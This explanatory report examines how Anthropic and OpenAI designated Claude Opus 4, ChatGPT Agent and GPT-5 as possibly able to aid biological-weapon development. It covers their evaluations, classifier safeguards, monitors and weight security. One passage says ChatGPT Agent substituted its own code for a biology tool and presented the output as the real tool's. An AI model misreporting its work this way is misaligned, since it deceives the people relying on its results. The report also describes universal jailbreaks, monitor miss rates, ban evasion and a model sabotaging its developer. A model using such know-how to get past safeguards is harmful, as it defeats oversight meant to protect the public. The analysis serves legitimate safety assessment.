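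ChatGPT Agent's results on SecureBio's other tests were uneven. Like o3, it failed the 15 hard virology questions. During two other tests, the product seemed to change and began answering after one short step of reasoning, and its scores dropped below o3's. It did almost perfectly on a DNA design exercise and partly succeeded at a simulated task that would help someone obtain a pathogen. When it could not run a biological design tool, it wrote a substitute and presented the output as the real tool's.

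OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at an average of about 7.7 out of 10, and thought its factual answers approached those of a specialist. They saw substantial uplift, particularly for graduate students and for researchers from other fields with laboratory experience.

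This was probably the most worrying evidence OpenAI had, but it doesn't fit the High threshold exactly. OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a basic background, and a graduate student with laboratory experience has more than that. The experts thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. They were most concerned about a resourceful novice who kept trying, but nobody tested whether such a person would succeed.

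### How small gains can add up

OpenAI based the designation on its argument that small gains add up when earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, rather than on any one of these results.

Suppose models become dangerous at an ability level of 70 on some scale, but nobody knows the threshold, and tests can be off by 5 points in either direction. If five successive models have true abilities of 60, 63, 66, 69 and 72, each will look much like the one before. A developer that asks only whether the latest model is notably more dangerous than its predecessor will clear all five, even though the last is 12 points above the first and past the threshold. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline avoids this mistake.

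Anthropic was wary of the same effect, which it called "frog-boiling". On a test of unusual biological engineering, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41, with wide error margins on both. Anthropic was using the test to check whether Opus 4 might need ASL-4, and treated the similar scores as only weak evidence that the model did not.

The argument depends on the earlier models having been close to the threshold. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that several biology evaluations showed its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices. The post gives this statement as an example of poor explanation, because companies usually do not say why their results imply that a model is safe. A claim that a model is nearly dangerous needs the same explanation. Unless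 OpenAI can say what score would have put o3 over the threshold, outsiders cannot tell how far below it o3 was, or whether a small improvement would take it over.

ChatGPT Agent was better at finding and combining written sources. This brings it closer to the threshold if a novice's main obstacle is finding the right paper, but further gains in literature search might not bring it much closer if the obstacle is delicate bench work. OpenAI's experts thought practical skills remained an obstacle for beginners, and the company's protocol test suggested only a modest gain in troubleshooting.

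The argument also doesn't show which release crossed the threshold. It would apply to any model slightly better than one close to the threshold, so OpenAI could have used it one model earlier or later. July 2025 therefore shouldn't be treated as the date when OpenAI's models became dangerous. This doesn't mean OpenAI should have waited to make the designation, since a developer that waits until one release is visibly different from the last may wait too long.

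### GPT-5 and its similarity to o3

GPT-5, released three weeks after ChatGPT Agent, showed even less sign of a jump. o3 was still OpenAI's best model on the tacit-knowledge questions, and ChatGPT Agent kept the highest score on the protocol questions, where every model still scored below the median expert. The version of gpt-5-thinking without refusals seemed able to bring together information on all five stages of creating a biological threat, but OpenAI had described ChatGPT Agent and o3 in much the same way.

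OpenAI added one new test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves, changing several steps if a procedure came from a publication. They wrote three questions about each procedure, describing a realistic mistake and its result. Because the procedures were not available online, a model could not look up the answer. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking scored highest of the models tested, one percentage point above o3.

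SecureBio also assessed the model, this time running each test ten times. Its main results, as average percentages of correct answers, were as follows.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Very hard biology questions | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not reported |

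Both models comfortably beat the experts, who answered questions chosen to suit their specialities. But gpt-5-thinking was slightly behind o3 on three of the four tests. On a long virology design task, versions of the two models that did not refuse requests scored 0.825 and 0.830. SecureBio also found the models broadly similar when it made its own attempts to draw out dangerous help.

SecureBio had found ChatGPT Agent better than o3 at tasks that required searching for sources, but it reported no comparable advance for GPT-5. OpenAI had not designated o3 as High. There was hardly any gain to add, so the argument from accumulated gains gives little support for GPT-5's High designation. The results better fit OpenAI's other explanation, that it mainly wanted to be ready for later, more capable versions.

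### Why the scores could not settle the question

Most of these tests measured how well a model answers questions or helps someone write a plan, so better results would not have removed the doubt. Making a biological weapon also takes equipment, materials and manual skill. Ho and Berg point out that sceptics regard these physical requirements as the main barrier, and that the companies' evaluations barely tested them. They think sceptics may exaggerate the importance of manual skill, but also that only physical trials could properly answer the objection.

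In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight participants, some using Claude and others only the internet. It found no evidence that Claude helped, and participants in both groups did surprisingly well. This could be reassuring, because Claude made no visible difference, or worrying, because the need for manual skill was expected to stop beginners and did not stop these. The trial was too small, and its procedures fairly basic, so it could not strongly support either conclusion. Anthropic was helping to fund a larger study, but a large laboratory trial with novices did not report results until 2026, well after all three releases.

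Laboratory trials also have weaknesses. Ho and Berg note that a trial could overstate the danger by giving participants equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or by setting too simple a task. It could also understate the danger, since a real attacker might be more determined and have far more time.

The problem with the question sets was that models had become too good at them. Bryce Cai of SecureBio reported in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that frontier models' scores were rising on all the biology tests his team tracked. A model that does badly on a virology test probably cannot help much with virology, so a low score is reassuring. A high score may mean that the model is dangerous or only that it is good at answering questions. As scores rise, the tests gradually become less useful for ruling out danger, and they still cannot confirm it.

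Testers call a test "saturated" when it is no longer useful in this way, but they don't all mean the same thing by the word. Anthropic described the virology troubleshooting test as saturated because even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it had cleared, had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, since the best model at the time, o3, had answered only 43.8% correctly. The test could still show which of two models was better at virology, but beating the experts was no longer a sign that a model might have reached Anthropic's threshold, so the test could not help Anthropic rule that out.

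*Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes the resulting stalemate. One side says that a model with excellent biology scores could soon teach terrorists to make a deadly virus. The other replies that the tests measure facts anyone could have looked up. The essay proposes tests hard enough that success would be difficult to dismiss. Such tests would help confirm that a model is dangerous, but a model that failed them might still be over the threshold, so a company would also need easier tests.

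A low score may also reflect poor elicitation. Testing versions without refusals does not fully solve this, because removing refusals can damage other abilities. On SecureBio's human-pathogen test, the version of gpt-5-thinking without refusals scored 42.9%, nearly 11 points below the ordinary version. Anthropic also found that the released versions of its models did better on one of the long virology tasks than the versions it had prepared for testing. Anthropic's report to the decision-makers included the scores from every version it tested.

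Scores also depend on how testers count attempts. On Anthropic's unusual-engineering questions, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it scored 0.81 when only the best of 30 answers to each question counted. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would not know which answer was right. That is reasonable for a beginner working alone, but the average understates how much the model would help someone who could check its answers.

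OpenAI's description of its results as a lower bound is not strictly accurate for every test. A model that can browse may find answers online and score higher than it would by reasoning alone, as o3 seems to have done on the protocol questions. A score can therefore overstate the skill the test was meant to measure while still understating what an attacker could achieve.

Neither company had published a rule for turning scores into a decision about the threshold, so even perfectly accurate scores would not have settled whether a model had crossed it. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not specified, in any of their published evaluations, a score at which the risk became serious. Anthropic did publish such scores, but Claude Opus 4 was above some and below others, and there was no formula for combining the results. OpenAI's 36.4% mark for TroubleshootingBench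 was an improvement, but it was based on experts' performance. To connect it to the High threshold, OpenAI would still have to show that a model that troubleshoots as well as a good scientist enables a novice to create a biological threat.

Outsiders also have to take much of this evidence on trust. Publishing the full questions or grading rubrics might help attackers, but Ho and Berg argue that companies also leave out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores in Anthropic's planning trial. They add that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a dangerous capability brings extra work and restrictions. This gives outsiders less reason to trust a company that clears its own model. It also makes the three designations somewhat more credible as signs of real doubt, at least where the company had no other reason to make them.

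Researchers drew different lessons from this weak evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argued that policy should be based on precise accounts of how AI would increase the risk and on tests with clear controls and realistic conditions, and should not rely on or require less rigorous assessments. Ho and Berg agreed that the existing tests were not strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating its safeguards, because the tests suggested the danger was plausible and could not rule it out.

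## Which safeguards a designation triggers and who decides they are enough

After a designation, both frameworks call for a second assessment, which covers the safeguards. Anthropic must show that it meets the ASL-3 Standard, and OpenAI must show that it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Each company picks measures to reach a stated goal instead of following a fixed checklist, then tests them and decides for itself whether they are good enough.

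In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its policy's detailed technical and operational requirements for ASL-3 with broader goals so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more about the risks.

### What ASL-3 required against misuse

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires Anthropic to make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The RSP divides this requirement into seven criteria, and Anthropic published a list of the measures it counted towards each.

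| Criterion | What Anthropic has to show | What it reported for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It has mapped the ways someone could misuse the model catastrophically | Consultations with biosecurity specialists |
| Defence in depth | Each layer can catch what another misses | Classifiers, later monitoring, a bug bounty, threat intelligence |
| Red-teaming | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Attacks by testers during research and before release, and the bug bounty |
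| Rapid remediation | It finds and fixes breaches before they add meaningful risk | Retraining the classifiers within days to weeks |
| Monitoring | Evidence, specified in advance, that risk is within the accepted range | Later monitoring, the bug bounty, threat intelligence |
| Trusted users | Customers with fewer restrictions are subject to equivalent controls | Vetting of organisations and continued monitoring |
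| Third-party environments | The model meets the same criteria on partners' platforms | The same classifiers and access rules |

The specialists, from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, told Anthropic that making such weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill and often fails. Most of the help a model could give would therefore be spread over many conversations and a long period. An attacker could gain a lot from getting forbidden answers reliably for months, but would gain little from just one.

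A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its restrictions, and a universal jailbreak does so reliably across many questions. Anthropic aimed its new ASL-3 safeguards at universal jailbreaks. It did not try to stop narrower ones, or to keep the model from giving out single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. Getting one alarming answer out of Claude Opus 4 would therefore not show that the safeguards had failed.

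### The classifiers

The main new safeguard was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, language models that read both the user's messages and Claude's answers as they appear and block dangerous material. To build them, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly permissible but relevant to weapons. It generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. An attacker now had to get past both the classifiers and Claude's own training to refuse.

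Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an earlier test of a classifier prototype, in which 183 outsiders spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to answer ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and came close to preventing universal ones.

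Those figures describe a different system from the one that guarded Claude Opus 4. Before the launch, Anthropic ran another bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses, to test the newer classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The bounty and other tests revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and Anthropic said it had found effective fixes. Anthropic also published a separate report on its deployment safeguards, covering the tests and whether the measures were sufficient overall.

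*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which presents a successor system, reports that the first-generation classifiers required 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of real traffic, or about one request in 260. It says these burdens limited the system's practical use. Anthropic said that the version it released raised far fewer false alarms than the research version, and that it expected the extra computing to be only moderate. Further testing for the paper also found two more classes of attack on the earlier classifiers.

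Anthropic initially applied the classifiers only to biological weapons, one of the four kinds of weapon that CBRN-3 covers. Anthropic said in a footnote to its May report that it was considering extending them to some of the other threats. Whether this met the standard depends on what "the capability in question" means. If it means everything in CBRN-3, Anthropic was relying mainly on older safeguards, such as refusal training, for three of the four kinds of weapon. If it means only the abilities Anthropic could not rule out, the focus on biology is easier to defend, because most of the worrying test results were about biology.

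The red-teaming and monitoring criteria also leave a lot to judgement. For red-teaming, the RSP doesn't set a number of hours or a pass mark, because the right mark depends partly on how quickly the company can detect and fix a jailbreak. This is reasonable, since a jailbreak that works for a day is less dangerous than one that works for months. Under the monitoring criterion, Anthropic is supposed to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was acceptable, but its list of measures named the tools it would use to gather evidence and not the results it would accept.

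### Protecting the weights

A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without classifiers, monitoring or bans. The ASL-3 Security Standard therefore requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and broad, untargeted campaigns by states. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

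Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires. Company computers run only approved software, and some changes to important code need extra review.

Anthropic considered one control more experimental, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights filled one terabyte and outgoing traffic could not exceed 10 megabytes a second, copying them out would take about 28 hours, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic called its version preliminary and expected to reach sufficiently low limits only over time.

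One of the few numbers in the standard is an expectation that 5–10% of employees will work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent roles". The standard also calls for plans to audit the security programme, and Anthropic said that outside auditors had already suggested improvements to the initial design. Its list of remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some controls evidently did not yet apply everywhere when the model came out.

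### The change to the insider rule

Anthropic changed the security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. In version 2.1 of the RSP, it had promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promises to mitigate only "basic insider risk" and excludes all sophisticated insiders, as well as anyone a state has compromised.

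The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has lasting access or can request temporary access. An engineer with no skill at stealing weights is therefore a sophisticated insider if their job lets them request temporary access, and the standard no longer requires Anthropic to protect the weights against that engineer.

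Anthropic calls this "a minor revision". It argues in the changelog that the CBRN-3 danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It adds that few employees could steal the weights, so leaving those employees out does not significantly affect the risk. The ASL-3 Security Standard also applies to models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic argues that the main worry is that the model itself might sabotage the company from inside, which generally does not depend on theft.

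Critics thought the change might be much larger. Anthropic had not published how many employees could request access, and if ordinary research requires it, the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff. They also pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not secure against its own engineers may struggle to stop a hacker who has stolen an engineer's login. Readers of the policy have disagreed about whether "insiders" could include staff at the data centres that host the models.

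Anthropic partly addresses the risk of stolen accounts. Its standard covers criminal groups however they get in, and its rule requiring a second person's approval makes one hijacked account less useful. But that rule also protects against dishonest employees, so if it worked well, it is hard to see why Anthropic needed to exclude them from the standard.

Its argument that few people could steal the weights is weaker, because the small number of possible thieves does not limit the damage one could do. A single employee could steal the weights, and one copy put online could reach thousands of people. Anthropic itself wrote in the report on its safeguards that theft could give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" that its threat model depends on. Theft may still be less likely than a jailbreak.

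The timing led critics to suspect that Anthropic could not meet the old standard and lowered it to pass. Anthropic said at the launch that it would keep improving its protections against "more sophisticated insider threats", so it regarded that work as unfinished. But version 2.1 required it to deal with most insider risk, not all of it, so unfinished protections might have been enough. The company might also have used temporary measures. The published evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic fell short of the old standard.

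The episode shows that Anthropic controls the standard as well as the safeguards. Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic published the new wording and its reasons, which allowed critics to object. The change added to complaints about shifting commitments, including one in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the company had still not publicly defined ASL-4.

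### The safeguards on ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's framework requires staff to identify the plausible routes to severe harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure those safeguards and what result is good enough. For misuse, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that the company would catch them in time if they did, or that it gives access only to people it can trust.

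For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI considered two main routes to biological harm. In the first, the model helps a novice make a known biological threat, which is the danger that defines High capability. In the second, which outside specialists had identified, the model helps an expert create, modify or use a known threat. OpenAI added protections against the second route as well, although its threshold did not require them. Like Anthropic, it concluded that an attacker would need to use the model persistently for weeks or months, and it made universal jailbreaks its main concern.

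As a first layer of protection, OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers on "dual-use" topics, which could be used for medicine or weapons. Biosecurity specialists then wrote prompts meant to defeat this training. The model responded safely to 87.9% of them, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had not designated as High. On a set of risky prompts resembling real use, ChatGPT Agent responded safely to 96.9%.

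About one in eight of the specialists' prompts therefore got past the training. OpenAI added a two-stage monitor to catch such cases. It checks users' messages, the model's use of outside tools and its final answers. A fast classifier first picks out anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether that material is dangerous and should be blocked.

OpenAI measured each stage by its recall, the share of relevant material it catches. The first stage's recall was 0.96 on material resembling ordinary traffic. The second stage's was 0.84 on a deliberately difficult set, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. OpenAI accepted more false alarms in return for higher recall. In the difficult set, about 35% of what the second stage flagged was harmless, and in real use such mistakes would block legitimate work.

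If both stages of the monitor performed in use as they did in testing, and their errors were unrelated, the monitor would miss about 20% of dangerous answers. About 12% of the hardest prompts got past the model's training, so a rough estimate is that 2.4% would get past both the training and the monitor. The true figure could be higher, because a monitor that works similarly to the model may fail on the same prompts, or lower, because the second stage's test cases were unusually hard.

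Even a 2.4% chance of success per attempt would be too high if users could keep trying, because someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also needs to notice the failed attempts. It uses automated systems and human reviewers to find and ban people seeking help with biological threats, and may report extreme cases to the police. When it ran two days of its testers' activity through this process, reviewers received and banned every active tester's account.

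A ban works only if the banned user cannot return with another account. OpenAI said it had measures against people who use several accounts, but did not report how well they worked. In the blog post *ChatGPT Agent*, Zach Stein-Perlman did not expect bans to be effective, because banned users could return. He thought the weakest assumption in OpenAI's case was that users would be unable to jailbreak the system persistently.

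OpenAI was also building a trusted access programme for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence. They would get detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the system would still block help with weapons. This makes the safeguards less of an obstacle to honest researchers, but safety then depends partly on how well OpenAI vets customers and how secure those customers' systems are.

### What testers found

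Before releasing ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had 16 testers with relevant doctorates try to defeat its safeguards. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. In each of these cases, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial weaknesses, each of which overcame some layers but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. It still found ChatGPT Agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

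The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found more serious problems. Over four rounds of testing, it identified seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. The institute had advantages an ordinary attacker would lack, including access to the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy text. OpenAI fixed all seven and said it would send the institute the updated system for further testing. The system card therefore shows that OpenAI fixed the known weaknesses, but not how hard it would have been to find another.

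OpenAI also tested the safeguards in a trial with novices, using a version of ChatGPT Agent that already had protections. Participants took hour-long quizzes about producing two known biological threats, one quiz with only ordinary internet resources and the other with ChatGPT Agent as well. The average score on one topic was 44.7% without ChatGPT Agent and 50.5% with it. On the other topic, the averages were 37.8% and 36.9%.

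The trial is fairly good evidence against a large effect in that setting. OpenAI designed it to detect an effect of at least 0.6 standard deviations, which is substantial, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. An hour is also a poor substitute for the weeks or months in OpenAI's own threat model. Yet OpenAI relied on this trial when it judged that there was a low risk of a user gradually piecing together dangerous information from harmless-looking answers.

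### Do developers choose which safeguards count?

Developers largely decide for themselves which safeguards are enough. OpenAI says that its examples of safeguards "should not be construed as a definitive checklist". Staff choose the measures for a release, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can then find them sufficient, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of release. The company's leadership makes the final decision, as it does for designations. For ChatGPT Agent, the SAG found the safeguards sufficient based on an internal report, and OpenAI published a summary without information that might help attackers.

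There is a good case for letting developers choose the measures, but it is much harder to defend letting the company that wants to release the model also set the standard those measures must meet. A fixed list of measures could soon be out of date because attackers change their methods. A company could also implement everything on the list and still release a model that was easy to jailbreak.

OpenAI's framework requires a pass mark for each safeguard, but the system card gives very few. The first stage of OpenAI's monitor had to catch at least 95% of biology-related material, and it caught 96%. OpenAI gave no pass mark for the second stage, so readers cannot tell whether that stage's 84% was well above what the SAG wanted or just the best the monitor could do. The framework also suggests testing how many accounts someone can create without detection. OpenAI did not report such a test, although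 its case for the safeguards depends partly on banning accounts.

The framework's security requirements are firmer than the word "illustrative" suggests. OpenAI writes that it "will require" a list of practices for High models, including strict limits on access, staff on call around the clock and independent audits. Many of these are ordinary at well-run technology companies, and the list leaves room for interpretation, but an auditor could still check whether OpenAI follows it.

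OpenAI covered security briefly in the system card, mentioning access controls, limits on outgoing data and monitoring. It did not go through the required practices or report an audit, so Stein-Perlman could not tell whether general phrases such as "associated safeguards" were meant to include security. He thought OpenAI probably believed it met the High standard.

He also criticised OpenAI for not addressing misalignment, the possibility that a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend. The framework's guidelines for High biological capability require security and protection against misuse but do not mention misalignment. However, in a separate table on long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it may "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" for a model with High capability in any of the main risk areas. OpenAI calls this a "potential response", so it is unclear whether ChatGPT Agent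 needed such a report. A similar ambiguity led to a dispute in 2026 over OpenAI's cybersecurity models.

Still, both companies did more than announce that their models were safe. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, seven months before it used them. The plans were described as non-binding, but they included real-time classifiers, after-the-fact monitoring, rapid responses to jailbreaks and a requirement that several people approve access to the weights. This makes it less likely that Anthropic chose its main safeguards just to suit Claude Opus 4. OpenAI published unflattering results, including the seven universal attacks, and let outsiders who had good reason to find faults test the system.

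In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence, publishing a detailed system card and using outside testers. Teran is a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks. Teran also wrote that the real test would be how the safeguards performed in practice, and asked how well they would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would respond to attacks. The assessment therefore supports OpenAI's approach more than it supports the SAG's finding that the safeguards were sufficient.

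Stein-Perlman's overall view was similar. He called the misuse safeguards "moderately robust" and thought OpenAI's work was similar in quality to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and better than every other AI company's. But a company can do better than its competitors and still not do enough to contain the danger. Both frameworks let a company lower its safeguards in some circumstances if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Each company would have to acknowledge this publicly, and OpenAI would have to remain more protective than the competitor.

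Anthropic, like OpenAI, made its final decision internally in 2025. The same two executives judged the model's capabilities and its safeguards. Anthropic promised roughly yearly third-party reviews, but these would check whether it had followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the executives had received a report on the safeguards without judging whether the executives were right to accept it.

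Anthropic has since given outsiders a larger role. It has reorganised the RSP around regular risk reports and included rules for external review. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

Outsiders can do more to check safeguards against misuse than safeguards against theft. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a released model, and bug bounties reward success, so a company that sets its standard too low may soon find out. But outsiders can't lawfully break into the company's systems to see whether the model weights are secure. Independent audits are the obvious substitute, and both Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks provide for them. Anthropic's framework requires the company to share the findings with management, while OpenAI's also calls for a public summary.

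## Whether a provisional designation is ever confirmed or withdrawn

Anthropic left open the option of removing Claude Opus 4's ASL-3 safeguards and promised to keep evaluating the model, but it set no date for deciding. It does not appear to have announced a finding either way since then.

### What became of Claude Opus 4

By August 2025, Anthropic was already concentrating on the next level, ASL-4. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which covers an updated version of Opus 4, begins the biology results with tests for ruling out ASL-4, followed by "additional" automated tests for ASL-3.

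Nine months after the release, Anthropic returned to the original question in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all its models. The company still had "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed by Opus 4" and by its more advanced models, and wrote that models with ASL-3 safeguards "potentially do meet" the threshold. Rerunning the same tests would not remove any of the three sources of uncertainty it gave: it did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about the importance of hands-on skill, and its tests used stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

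By February 2026, Anthropic's best scores on the two long virology tasks had risen well above Opus 4's, to 89% and 91%, both over the 80% mark. Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, also beat the human baseline on all four parts of the general laboratory test, while Opus 4 had beaten it on three. Anthropic still did not confirm that any model had crossed the capability threshold.

Anthropic had not repeated the trial in which people drafted weapons plans. Its February report reuses Opus 4's results for Opus 4.6. The report gives the "ASL-3 threshold" as an uplift of 2.8, and Opus 4's result had been just below that.

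Anthropic changed the safeguards for Opus 4 while the designation stayed in place, and the changes did not depend on a finding that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic had counted after-the-fact monitoring of conversations towards several of the ASL-3 criteria, but by February it had "de-emphasized" this monitoring because the results were not useful enough to prioritise. It had also repeatedly altered its classifiers to make them harder to defeat and cheaper to run.

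Anthropic then changed the threshold too, in its February 2026 rewrite of the RSP. CBRN-3 covered four kinds of weapon, while its successor covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". If Anthropic found today that Opus 4 was below the new threshold, that would not strictly show that the model was below the old one in May 2025.

### How later models inherited the designation

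Since launching Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 safeguards for every model with similar or greater general capabilities, which it judges from automated tests. By February 2026, the rule covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed on ASL-2, although it scored 76% on one of the long virology tasks.

The rule is a sensible precaution, because a company that cannot rule out that one model has crossed the threshold will usually be unable to rule it out for a more capable one. But the rule judges later models by comparison with Opus 4, and Anthropic never established whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. General ability is also an imperfect guide to ability in biology. Anthropic had removed some training data to limit dangerous capabilities, so a model could improve less at biology than at most other things.

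Anthropic's later system cards call the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and the threshold for novel ones CB-2. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that "we treat the model as having 'CB-1' capabilities" but "judge" that it does not cross CB-2. Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July, and its September system card treats Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the same threshold.

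The wording is still precautionary. Unlike "judge", which states a conclusion, "treat" describes a decision about safeguards, which a company could make whether it believed the model had crossed the threshold or did not know. Anthropic came closer to a finding when it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". However, the lower threshold concerns people with only basic technical training, so this is not quite a confirmation either.

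For a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic did estimate the uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and considered it limited, though with some uncertainty.

Outside reviewers have also moved on to the higher threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines whether the model could replace the rare expertise needed to design a novel weapon. It finds that Anthropic's negative answer depends mostly on test sessions in which people found the model's strategic judgement and ideas lacking.

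OpenAI carried its biology designation from model to model with even less explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February, says the company was treating this programming model as High in biology "like other recent models". For biology, the card does not repeat OpenAI's 2025 statement that it lacked definitive evidence, although it uses very similar words about the model's cybersecurity designation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, says the company was "continuing to treat" the next model as High in biology.

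The results for GPT-5.3-Codex did not explain why the caveat no longer appeared. The model scored about the same as its predecessors on tacit knowledge and on TroubleshootingBench, and every model shown still scored below the median expert on the published protocols. The designation had become the default for the GPT-5 series.

OpenAI disclosed that it counts refusals as correct answers when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes a model harder to clear. GPT-5.3-Codex refused to answer, or deliberately limited its answer to, 8.3% of the tacit-knowledge questions, so this rule could have raised its score by up to 8.3 percentage points.

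### A trial in a real laboratory

The closest thing to a direct test of these designations was done outside the companies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 novices in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

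The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without chatbots. The first group could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3. GPT-5 was available only for roughly the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. None of the models had safety classifiers switched on.

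The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants first practised measuring small volumes of liquid. They then had to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth, assemble two pieces of DNA, and use cells to produce a modified virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. Finally, they had to measure RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

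The main measure was whether a person completed all three middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (rate ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

People with chatbots did better on some tasks. In the cell task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without chatbots, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%. The chatbot group also finished that task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

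After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so no benefit or a slight disadvantage remained possible.

The chat records help explain why the benefit was not larger. Chatbots gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

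### Why the trial neither confirms nor clears

People often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. In the main comparison here, nine people succeeded. One more success would have brought the chatbot group level, and two more would have put it ahead. The confidence interval ranges from a large reduction in success to an increase of more than two and a half times.

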